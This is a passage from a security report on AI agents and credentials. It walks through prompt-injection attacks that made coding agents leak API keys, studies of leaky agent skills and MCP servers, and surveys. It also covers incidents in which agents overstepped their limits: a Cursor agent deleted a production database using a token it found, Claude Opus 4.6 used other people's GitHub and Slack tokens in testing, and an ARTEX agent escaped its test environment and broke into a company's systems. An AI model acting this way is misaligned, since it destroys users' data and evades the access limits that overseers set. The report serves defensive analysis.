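Other companies besides Anthropic had this problem. On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked on three agents. In the table, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.

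| Agent | Where the hidden instructions were | Result | Vendor's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Credentials appeared in a security finding or a log | Called it critical and blocked one command | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | The agent revealed a full API key | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions | $1,337 |
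| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Invisible comment in an issue | The agent got past GitHub's protections against credential theft | Called it a known limitation of the design | $500 |

The Copilot attack is the most worrying because Guan got past three protections that GitHub had added outside the model. According to ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*, a copy of Guan's own account, GitHub filtered secrets out of the environment, scanned output for them and restricted network traffic.

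The attacks also had limits. A person has to assign an issue to Copilot before the agent reads it, although that person wouldn't see the hidden comment. The other two agents can start automatically. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from a fork, a separate copy of the project. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, so they could steal keys through a pull request only if the project had chosen less protective settings. Workflows that react to new issues don't have this safeguard.

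Guan considers the fixes incomplete. He told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings but left the agent's tools unchanged, and that Anthropic blocked one command instead of allowing only the commands a security review needs. He believes the attack on Claude would still work with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

Users may also not know they need to update. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies had published an advisory or given the flaws CVE numbers, which security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. Guan knew of users who had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Projects often pin versions so that a malicious update can't reach them, but they then also miss security fixes unless someone tells them.

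### Brokers, locked vaults and narrower tokens

All these agents could read text from strangers, access a secret and send data somewhere an attacker could read it. The standard protections would have stopped only some of the attacks.

| Attack | Credential broker | Locked vault | Narrower token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet: one stolen login | Only if the agent could not also open the web vault | Would stop it | Does not apply to a password |
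| Comet: account takeover | Would not stop it | Would stop it | Does not apply to a password |
| RyotaK: control of the code | Only if the workflow's proof of identity was also out of reach | Nobody is there to unlock it | Might stop it, depending on other workflows |
| Microsoft, and Comment and Control: stolen API key | Would stop the theft | Nobody is there to unlock it | Would limit the damage |

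Comet's users already had something close to a broker, since 1Password's extension can fill in a password without the agent needing access to it. This didn't help because the web vault showed the same password to anyone signed in.

In a GitHub workflow, a broker on another machine could keep the Anthropic API key out of Claude's environment. But the workflow would have to prove its identity to the broker, and RyotaK stole that kind of proof. The broker would therefore also have to reject requests from any machine other than the one running the workflow.

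Locking the vault would have stopped both Comet attacks, but the agent then couldn't sign in to anything with the user's saved passwords. The user could unlock the vault for a task that needs a login and lock it again before asking Comet to read invitations, though few people are likely to do this consistently. When a workflow runs at night, nobody is there to unlock its credentials. The closest equivalent to locking the vault is to withhold secrets from any run that a stranger can start, as GitHub does for pull requests from forks.

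A narrower token would have helped against RyotaK's first attack, because a token that can only edit issues cannot directly change code. In the second attack, however, permission to edit issues was enough to start a chain that ended with control of the code, because another program trusted those issues. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the token's holder had permission to edit issues and, through that program, authority over the code. To know what a token can do, an administrator therefore has to check every workflow that reads what the token can change.

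Narrowing an API key's scope mainly limits the damage if the key is stolen. Microsoft recommends using a separate key for each workflow and setting up alerts for when a key is used from an unfamiliar address.

Microsoft also recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. Removing any one of these would have stopped the thefts from Comet and from the GitHub workflows. But even a simple agent that labels bug reports seems to need all three, because it reads strangers' text, has an API key for its model and changes labels on GitHub.

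One way to follow the rule is to split the work. A broker could hold the API key, and the agent, which would have no GitHub token, could output only the name of a label. An ordinary program would then apply the label if it is on a list of permitted ones. A hidden instruction could still cause a wrong label, but the agent would have no secret to reveal and no way to edit an issue. This works because labelling has only a few possible results. An agent that writes code can't be limited to a list, so a person would have to review its changes before they take effect.

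## Repository measurements and surveys of practice

The attacks by Zenity and RyotaK show that agents can lose credentials. To find out how many people run agents in a way that exposes credentials, researchers have scanned published code and surveyed staff at companies that use agents. The scans cover only what researchers can download. The surveys also cover private practice, but respondents may not know what their agents do, and companies that sell protections paid for the two main surveys.

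### From 170,226 skills to 520 leaks

A skill is an add-on package for an agent, with written instructions for a task and usually some scripts. To have an agent file GitHub issues, a developer might install a skill that explains the steps and includes a script that calls GitHub. The script often runs directly on the developer's computer, with the same access to the keys stored there that the developer has.

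In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Skills remaining | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 170,226 | Copied all current and past skills on 12 February 2026 |
| Sample | 17,022 | Chose one in ten at random |
| Candidates | 3,156 | Searched for credential keywords, then for code or text that handled credentials in a risky way |
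| Flagged | 1,427 | Ran each candidate and looked for suspicious behaviour |
| Confirmed | 520 | Compared the behaviour with what the skill claimed to do |

The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake keys. Each key had a unique marker, so they could trace a leak to one skill. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with malicious instructions in content the skill read. A skill went on to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one attack run. The review cleared 907 skills, because sending a key to the service it belongs to is often what a skill should do.

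The 520 confirmed skills had 1,708 separate issues and made up 3.1% of the sample. The sample is large enough that sampling error is small, so the whole marketplace probably had between 4,800 and 5,600 such skills by the same criteria. About half of the sampled skills contained no credential keywords. Among the other 8,679, the rate was 6%, which is more relevant to someone installing a skill that needs a login.

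The true number may be higher because the code analysis followed credentials only in Python and JavaScript, and it could miss a script that copied a key to another variable before sending it. Chen and colleagues count every skill equally, whether it has no users or thousands.

### Why printing a key exposes it

Most of the affected skills, 437 of the 520, were careless rather than malicious. They had 1,371 issues of four kinds.

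| Issue | Number | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| The skill prints a credential in logs, debugging output or replies | 1,007 | 352 |
| The code, documentation or settings contain a credential | 249 | 107 |
| The skill passes a credential in a command's arguments or a web address | 110 | 77 |
| A credential remains in a temporary file or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printed credentials make up 73.5% of these issues. Developers often print a value to check that their code works, which does little harm when the output appears only on their own screens. But an agent's software adds whatever a script prints to the model's context window, so a forgotten debugging line exposes the credential to the model.

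One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and the refresh token that renews it. Anyone able to steer the agent could then ask it to repeat the tokens, and Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a prompt injection. A credential broker would help with many skills that print credentials, but perhaps not this one, because its tokens appear to come from Google's reply to a login.

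Chen and colleagues count a printed key as a leak even if no attacker ever sees it. That is reasonable, because the key has reached the model and possibly its provider's logs, but it means the count of 1,007 issues doesn't measure how many keys were stolen.

They also blame AI coding tools for spreading the habit of writing keys into code, because 72% of the skills with such keys showed signs of AI help in their development history. They give no comparable figure for skills without such keys. That share might be just as high, since people who publish skills for agents presumably use AI to write most of their code.

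### Malicious skills

The other 83 skills, about one in every 205 sampled, were deliberate attacks. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. Another was presented as a cryptocurrency trading tool but contained a disguised command that downloaded a program, which showed a fake macOS password window.

A broker is less useful against these 83 skills than against carelessly written ones. Chen and colleagues found code for taking remote control of the computer in 55 of the 83. An attacker with that control could use whatever connections the agent had, even without seeing a key. SkillsMP removed all 83 after the researchers reported them.

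### What "exploitable" means in the study

Chen and colleagues judged 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that a credential leaked through printed output, a file or the network while the skill ran. The other 54 had a key in their published code but did not leak it when they ran. The researchers used fake keys when they ran the skills, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone could break into 466 real accounts.

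The paper also says these 466 skills leaked during normal use, which doesn't fit its own classification. The researchers describe 237 skills as behaving normally without an attack; these leaked in at least one attack run but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. Only the remaining 283, or 54%, leaked consistently on ordinary tasks.

For those 237 skills, the agent may be partly responsible for the exposure. Claude Code revealed a key after reading text that told it to, and it might have done the same with a different skill installed. The researchers report no runs in which the agent read the same text without the skill.

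Leaked keys were also hard to remove. Developers deleted them from 107 repositories after the researchers contacted them (the paper elsewhere reports that they fixed 91.6% of such cases), but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks owned by other people. Deleting a key from the original repository does not remove it from the forks, so the owner has to revoke the key. Chen and colleagues call the copied keys "active" but do not describe testing whether they still worked.

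### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers far more code, though not only code for agents. The company counted 28.65 million new leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits (saved sets of changes) grew by 43%, so the rate fell slightly, from nearly 16 secrets per 1,000 commits to just under 15.

The number of leaked keys for AI services grew faster, by 81% to about 1.28 million, but these were still only 4.5% of the total. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian greatly expanded the range of AI keys it could recognise that year.

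GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But in its monthly figures, the rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without AI. (The 3.2% figure is inconsistent with these, because an average for the year can't be higher than the highest month.) Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, so the rate per line may have been similar. GitGuardian acknowledges that a person usually still decided to publish the code.

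GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for MCP servers on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it tested them. The rest may include expired keys, examples, and working keys that GitGuardian could not check. The company partly blames official set-up guides, which often tell users to put a key or database password directly in the file.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the theft of keys from AI agents' configurations in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. The entry also appears in MITRE D3FEND as *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*. According to the entry, people often keep an agent's keys in poorly protected places for convenience, and an attacker who reads the configuration can then get into other systems directly. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model or even run the agent. The entry is evidence that security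 specialists recognise the technique, but it gives no figures to show how common it is.

### MCP servers that need keys and reveal them

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which required a credential. Of all the servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% on OAuth. A developer who installs a typical server therefore has to store a long-lived secret.

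Some servers then pass secrets to the model. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found possible leaks of sensitive data in 1,317 (12.4%). For example, a tool might include a token in its answer or in an error message. Both enter the context window, so data can leave the computer even if the server's code never sends it anywhere.

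This rate is four times the one for skills, but the two aren't comparable. Yan and colleagues included personal data such as email addresses, although credentials were the largest category of sensitive data they found. They also counted secrets written to logs that stay on the user's computer. They did not run the servers for this count, but used software to look for a path by which data could reach an output. Chen and colleagues did the same in the stage that produced 3,156 candidates, of which only 520 passed later checks.

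### Saved permissions in published packages

An agent's permission system can itself store a key where others can find it. When Claude Code asks for approval to run a command, one possible answer is "allow always". Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* traces what can happen next:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to call an online service, and the command it proposes includes the real token.
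2. The developer chooses "allow always".
3. Claude Code saves the whole command, token included, in a settings file in the project's folder.
4. The developer publishes the project on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Unless told otherwise, the publishing tool includes the settings file.

Lakera, an AI security company, monitored about 46,500 new and updated packages. It found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. That is about one in 13 of the settings files and one in 1,550 of the packages monitored. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials live, but Lakera does not report testing whether they worked, and its list includes passwords for test accounts.

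The number is small, but developers can easily make this mistake because they are trying to be careful about commands. Withdrawing a version from npm does not delete existing copies, so Lakera advises replacing any credential that appeared in a published file.

### What a scanner count leaves out

Public code contains only some of the secrets that agents can reach. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored and in 32.2% of the internal ones. The internal figure presumably comes from its customers, who may not be typical. GitGuardian also found that 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, where employees paste keys to fix urgent problems. An agent that can search a company's chats can read any keys pasted there.

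Developers' computers hold even more secrets. In November 2025, malicious npm packages known as Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of machines and published them. GitGuardian analyzed the data and found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so moving one copy to a vault would leave several for an agent to find. However, 59% of the machines were automated build systems, not people's own computers.

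Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how chat programs often save whole conversations, including any keys users typed, in local files, which repository scans also miss.

Other secrets appear only in running websites. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a scan by the security company Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens in the JavaScript that roughly 5 million web applications sent to visitors.

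Scanners can also miss secrets in files they can access. According to *Agent Audit* (2026), the code checkers Bandit and Semgrep do not interpret JSON, the format of most MCP settings files. A Lakera researcher says in bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* that common scanners look for keys in source code and often miss those inside saved commands.

Counts of live servers are even less stable. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches for MCP servers on the open internet in July 2026. The searches found about 640 confirmed servers in total, whereas an earlier estimate was more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses. Of the 464 servers found in the third search, 193 were missing from the results three days later. A percentage from one search may therefore describe only the servers online at that time.

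### 1Password's survey of 1,000 employees

1Password surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US companies with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half were developers, and half worked in IT or security. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports three results relevant to stored credentials.

The first finding is that 40% of developers give agents persistent access, which remains after the task ends. This is probably the most reliable of the three, because respondents were reporting their own habits. But it does not distinguish between a developer who leaves a read-only token connected and one who leaves an administrator's password in a file.

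The second is that 47% of developers agreed that they had seen an agent "take an unintended action after following instructions embedded in untrusted content". This describes prompt injection, but people tend to agree with survey statements, and this one did not specify a time period or whether the action caused harm. An agent that followed a harmless but outdated instruction in a project's documentation could count. Developers also rarely know for certain why an agent did something. Atwell quotes a 1Password executive who says the result fits the company's phishing benchmark, but most of the benchmark's tasks did not involve hidden instructions.

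The third result is that 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a security incident or breach because of non-human identities with too many permissions, compared with 27% of all respondents. A non-human identity is any account or key that a program uses, whether the program is an agent or an old nightly script. The difference might mean that agents cause incidents, or only that companies with many agents also have many other automated accounts. Several respondents may work for the same company, so the result does not show that a third of companies had an incident.

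The survey answers about what agents can reach are weaker evidence. Atwell reports that agents at 41% of organisations access data that nobody approved, and that they reach about twice as much as they should. But the underlying chart compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access, and does not measure what they actually read. Atwell concedes that no one has more than "a best guess" about what agents do. A third of the IT and security staff surveyed did not know how many agents or other non-human identities their company had.

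1Password recruited respondents through an online panel of volunteers. IT and security staff reported some bad habits more often than developers. For example, 30% of them said they stored secrets in plain text in an online repository, compared with 22% of developers. IT and security staff may handle more kinds of secrets, but some respondents may have answered carelessly.

1Password has an interest in the results. It is building a credential broker that links each credential to an agent and to the person who authorised it, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. Just over half of respondents said a full audit trail or clear accountability for each agent would make them more confident about using agents.

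### The Cloud Security Alliance survey for Aembit

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance analysed the answers. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

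Most of that agreement was mild, with 53% agreeing somewhat and 21% strongly. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Baron doesn't describe how the Alliance recruited respondents, and people who answer a survey about agent security may worry about it more than their colleagues do. If the 18% who said their organisations used no agents also answered this question, some of them were judging agents they had never run.

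The same survey also asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system. Of the respondents, 19% said often, 33% said sometimes, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% were unsure. Inherited access isn't quite the same problem as too much access, because an agent with its own account can also have too many permissions. Still, far fewer respondents reported frequent inheritance than agreed with the general statement about too much access.

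The Cloud Security Alliance overstated another result in its publicity, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. The 68% behind that title is everyone except the 32% who said they could distinguish AI agents from humans "very clearly", so it includes people who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them.

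Aembit has used the 74% figure in its marketing. Kaplan, in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, cites it beside a single dramatic incident without mentioning that most of the 74% only somewhat agreed. Kaplan then recommends short-lived credentials issued for one task, which is sound advice but also close to what Aembit sells.

### Reported habits and published code

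In 1Password's survey, 24% of developers admitted to writing credentials directly into code. Chen and colleagues found such credentials in 0.6% of the skills they sampled, and GitGuardian found secrets in 5.6% of public repositories. These figures are compatible, because a developer who hardcodes credentials in one project out of ten would answer yes to the survey, even though a scanner would find the other nine projects clean. People are also more careless with code they don't expect to publish, which would explain why GitGuardian's figure for internal repositories is much higher.

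1Password's survey listed eight ways of storing or sharing secrets, but it didn't cover printing a key while a program runs, which was the most common fault that Chen and colleagues found. A developer could keep every key in a vault, answer truthfully that all their methods were secure, and still publish a skill that prints a token into the model's context.

The survey and scan results are more consistent on how long credentials last. Only 9% of Baron's respondents said their organisation rarely or never replaced its agents' credentials, but another 33% didn't know. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Those secrets mostly predate today's agents, and owners who never noticed a leak had no particular reason to act. Still, the result suggests that credentials nobody tracks often stay valid for years.

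Neither repository scans nor surveys can establish whether agents have too much access. A scanner can detect a GitHub token, but the text of the token doesn't show which repositories it gives access to. A survey respondent may know that an agent has administrator rights without knowing which of them it needs. A company could find out by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it uses over several months, but none of these studies made that comparison.

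## Incidents in deployed systems

Incidents show how credentials are misused, while scans and surveys can show only that agents could misuse them. Some agents have caused damage without any attacker, and some have used credentials that nobody gave them for the task. In other cases, an attacker stole a key from an agent, or ran an agent to find and use keys that someone else had leaked.

### A production database deleted during a staging task

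PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the loss of its production database, the live one its customers rely on, to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the events a day later in a post on X. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, this is what happened:

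1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. A volume is a virtual disk, in this case at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume.
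5. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and its backups went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

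Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says the customer whose database an AI agent deleted has all its data back. Tom's Hardware reports the same in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate backups at another site for disasters. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

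### The scope of the PocketOS token

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says there was no warning that it could also delete volumes. Crane also claims that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that this token had the widest scope available and that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

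| Railway credential | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | Yes; the agent used this kind |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the workspace included production |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Not if limited to staging; probably yes if it covered production |
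| OAuth login | Whatever the user grants to an outside application | Depends on the permissions granted |

Both accounts are partly right. Railway offered tokens limited to a single environment, and one for staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that permits only one kind of operation. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token that could change them could probably delete the production volumes too.

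When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the deletion request itself, because a model's plausible account of its own behaviour may not match what caused that behaviour. The explanation also quotes a standing rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". As quoted, the rule didn't clearly apply, because deleting a disk through Railway's API is not a Git command. Kaplan omits "git" from the quotation, which makes the agent look more disobedient.

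### Protections that would have saved the database

An undo period would have been enough to prevent the data loss. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced a week after the incident that the API now has the same delay. The delay applies to requests from people, scripts and agents, and nobody has to judge in advance whether a request is a mistake, but it does not stop an agent from copying data out.

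Keeping the token off the disk would have prevented the request. PocketOS could have stored the token in a credential broker, but the broker would have had to check the contents of each request. Railway's API uses GraphQL, which sends different operations to the same address, so a rule based on addresses alone would not have blocked the deletion.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. An agent could easily type the name. Approval by text message would work only if the agent couldn't read the user's messages.

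Railway's own MCP server uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab recommends it and claims that this design makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and the PocketOS agent used a token it had found to bypass the routes Railway had designed for agents.

### Live passwords exposed during a code review

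*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a November 2026 case in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

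"Leaked" may mean only that the passwords entered the assistant's conversation, not that a thief obtained them. The owner should replace them either way. TechRadar tags the article with NordLayer, a network security vendor, so the case may come from vendor research. The assistant's admission is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's, but a log of the commands it ran could confirm what it read.

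If a broker had held the real passwords, the assistant would have found only dummy values. Telling it to read only the setting it needed would have been less reliable. Udinmwen says agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so a correction in one session may have no effect in the next. Removing the secrets from the assistant's environment might not have been enough either, because it also read whole configuration files.

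### Tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 used without permission

Similar searches had occurred before the PocketOS agent looked for a token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published two months earlier, assesses whether the model behaves as its developers intend. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video summary by Papirus, describes two cases from Anthropic's internal testing.

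In one incident, a user asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used it instead of asking the user for a credential. In the other, the model needed information from an internal knowledge base but had no tool to get it. It found a Slack token on the machine and used it to message a Slack bot. The American Bazaar reports the same two cases and adds that the model sometimes sent emails without approval.

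Neither summary gives a frequency, so the model might do this once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand. The cases closely resemble the deletion at PocketOS, where the same model solved a login problem with a credential meant for something else. In GitGuardian's test with planted credentials, an agent also searched for secrets without being told to, though it declined to use them.

Giving an agent a narrow token has a drawback, because more of the agent's requests will fail and each failure can prompt it to look for another credential. If a developer's computer also holds an administrator's token, the narrow token limits the agent only if it stops when it gets an error.

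*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the system card, objects that Anthropic lists such behaviour without investigating what in the training causes it. It adds that Anthropic's remedy, changing the instructions in Claude Code, does not work when the model operates graphical programs. Instructions also failed at PocketOS, where Crane had set explicit safety rules for the project.

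The most direct protection is to run the agent in a container or under a separate user account that contains only the agent's own credentials. The agent could then have searched the whole environment without finding a colleague's GitHub token. Tokens tied to a private key stored elsewhere would also have helped. A broker for the agent's own credential would have made no difference, because the agent used someone else's.

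GitHub would also have recorded the pull request under the name of the token's owner, who had no part in the task.

### The API key stolen from METR

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lost a key to an attacker who simply asked an agent for it. METR (2026) published a detailed account of the theft, which happened in March 2026:

1. A researcher ran agents on a personally rented server and controlled them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was open to the internet but required a Google login.
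2. The server held an API key for METR's account with a model provider. The key gave access to publicly available models.
3. The researcher had built the dashboard largely with AI. A flaw silently switched off the login check, which left the dashboard open to anyone for several days.
4. An attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.
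5. The attacker told an agent to reveal its API key, and also added an SSH key to the server in order to get back in later.
6. The attacker used the stolen credentials for three weeks.

The usage would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day, but the model's developer had given METR free credits. METR found no sign that the attacker obtained anything beyond that one key.

The dashboard treated anyone who opened it as the agent's user, so the attacker could make requests directly instead of using prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a web page. Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's requests from other text would have received the attacker's request as a user's request.

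METR gives several reasons why it overlooked the theft for so long. Its evaluations often use a lot of computing power, so heavy use and error messages about usage limits were normal. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits. The credits were also free, so the theft didn't produce a bill or use up a budget. METR says it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

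A broker would have kept the attacker from copying the key. But the attacker also had lasting access to the server and could have sent requests through the broker until METR shut the server down. The loss might have been similar unless the broker also capped spending. A short-lived key would have had the same weakness if the server could renew it.

Two other protections would have helped more. If the dashboard had refused everyone when its login check failed, the attacker could not have reached the agent. A daily spending limit would have limited the loss even after the theft. At $29,000 a day, stopping the attacker after two days would have kept the cost below $60,000. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started reviewing applications before researchers put them online, and tightened its rules about keeping its credentials on personal machines.

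One protection that did work was METR's separation of keys for public models from keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards. This researcher had only keys for public models, so the thief got a lot of free computing but no access to an unreleased model.

Keys for AI models are worth stealing because attackers can use them to run further attacks at the owner's expense. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* summarises an AWS report on agents that sent requests to decoy servers in October and November 2026. In the largest campaign, attackers used stolen model keys to run agents that searched for more credentials.

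### Five minutes from a GitHub search to a cloud vault

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) recounts an attack that Microsoft described in a report of 5 November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, which is in effect an application's password. The agent used it to sign in to Microsoft's login system as a service principal, an account for a program instead of a person. Its first requests to Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud vault, failed because they used the wrong version of the API. About 28 seconds later, it resent them with the right version and they succeeded. The agent began copying data from the vault five minutes after the search started.

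The agent used an account with permission to read the vault's contents, so the vault released them, as Bitwarden's vault does for an agent with an unlocked session. The access required neither prompt injection nor a flaw in the vault.

Help Net Security attributes the case to ARTEX, the open-source framework that GitGuardian used in its test, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and isn't an average. Other intrusions were slower, and an FBI alert said some attacks with ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

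Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release on 26 July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. Its author withdrew the code in October, but by then GitHub users had forked it more than 12,000 times.

ARTEX has also caused harm when no criminal was using it. During a researcher's security benchmark, the agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had obtained. WorkOS admitted that it was slow to detect the intrusion and has since cut its internal tools off from the internet. This would have prevented the break-in if the agent had no other way in.

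### Revoking a secret before an attacker uses it

The five minutes ran from the start of the search to the theft. The secret could have been public for an hour or several years before the search began. Help Net Security writes that the time between a leak and its first abuse is what has changed, but that time is unknown in this case.

A company has to revoke a secret in response to the leak itself, without waiting for signs of misuse. Suppose it can cancel a secret within an hour of an alert. That is fast enough if the alert comes when a developer publishes the secret and an attacker finds it three months later. If the first alert comes when the attacker logs in, the attacker may have taken the contents of the vault before anyone reads the alert.

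GitHub automatically scans public repositories, including old versions and side branches, for secrets at no charge. GitHub's documentation tells owners to replace an exposed credential immediately, according to Infobae. Many owners don't, judging by GitGuardian's retest of old leaks. A company could automatically revoke a secret as soon as a scanner finds it, but that may shut down a live application that still depends on the secret.

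Once an attacker has read a vault, the owner has to cancel the first compromised secret and also replace every other password and key the attacker may have copied. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes an intrusion in which the attacker added a new credential to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role. That credential would keep working after the owner revoked the original one.

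Several measures would have prevented or reduced the five-minute theft. Microsoft recommends managed identities, where the cloud platform confirms which application is calling, so developers have no secret to store or leak. Not every service supports them. If an application still needs a secret, limiting its account to the few vault entries it uses would reduce what a thief can copy. A broker for the company's own agents would have helped only if it could have kept the leaked secret out of the code.

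Decoys can help a company detect intrusions sooner. The company leaves a fake credential where an intruder would look and gets an alert when someone tries to use it. @IT reports that several kinds of decoys reduced attack traffic and made detection more accurate. An agent that tries every credential it finds is likely to trigger an alert. A decoy on a developer's computer might also reveal that a company's own agent is using tokens it wasn't given, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's tests.

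### Seven minutes of deletions in Azure

Microsoft also traced a destructive attack to a group it calls Storm-3168. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the attacker controlled two service principals in the victim's cloud. The attacker used the first to explore for about 15 hours. With the second, the attacker attempted more than 150 deletions and credential thefts in 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted storage accounts were deleted. Microsoft infers from the timing and the overlapping use of tokens that the attack was automated.

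Microsoft doesn't know how the attacker got the credentials. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that an employee of the victim had earlier posted one of the two secrets in a public GitHub issue. Someone later edited the post, but the secret remained readable in its edit history. Nobody has shown that the attacker found it there.

Fingerprints, passkeys and second login factors for employees would not have stopped this attack, because an application signs in without a person present. Resource locks, which block deletion until someone removes them, saved part of the data. Like Railway's undo period, they work even if nobody recognises the caller as an attacker. An attacker whose account can remove locks could still delete the data, so the application's account shouldn't have that permission. With narrower roles, the second service principal could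 have deleted far less.

### Which incidents become public

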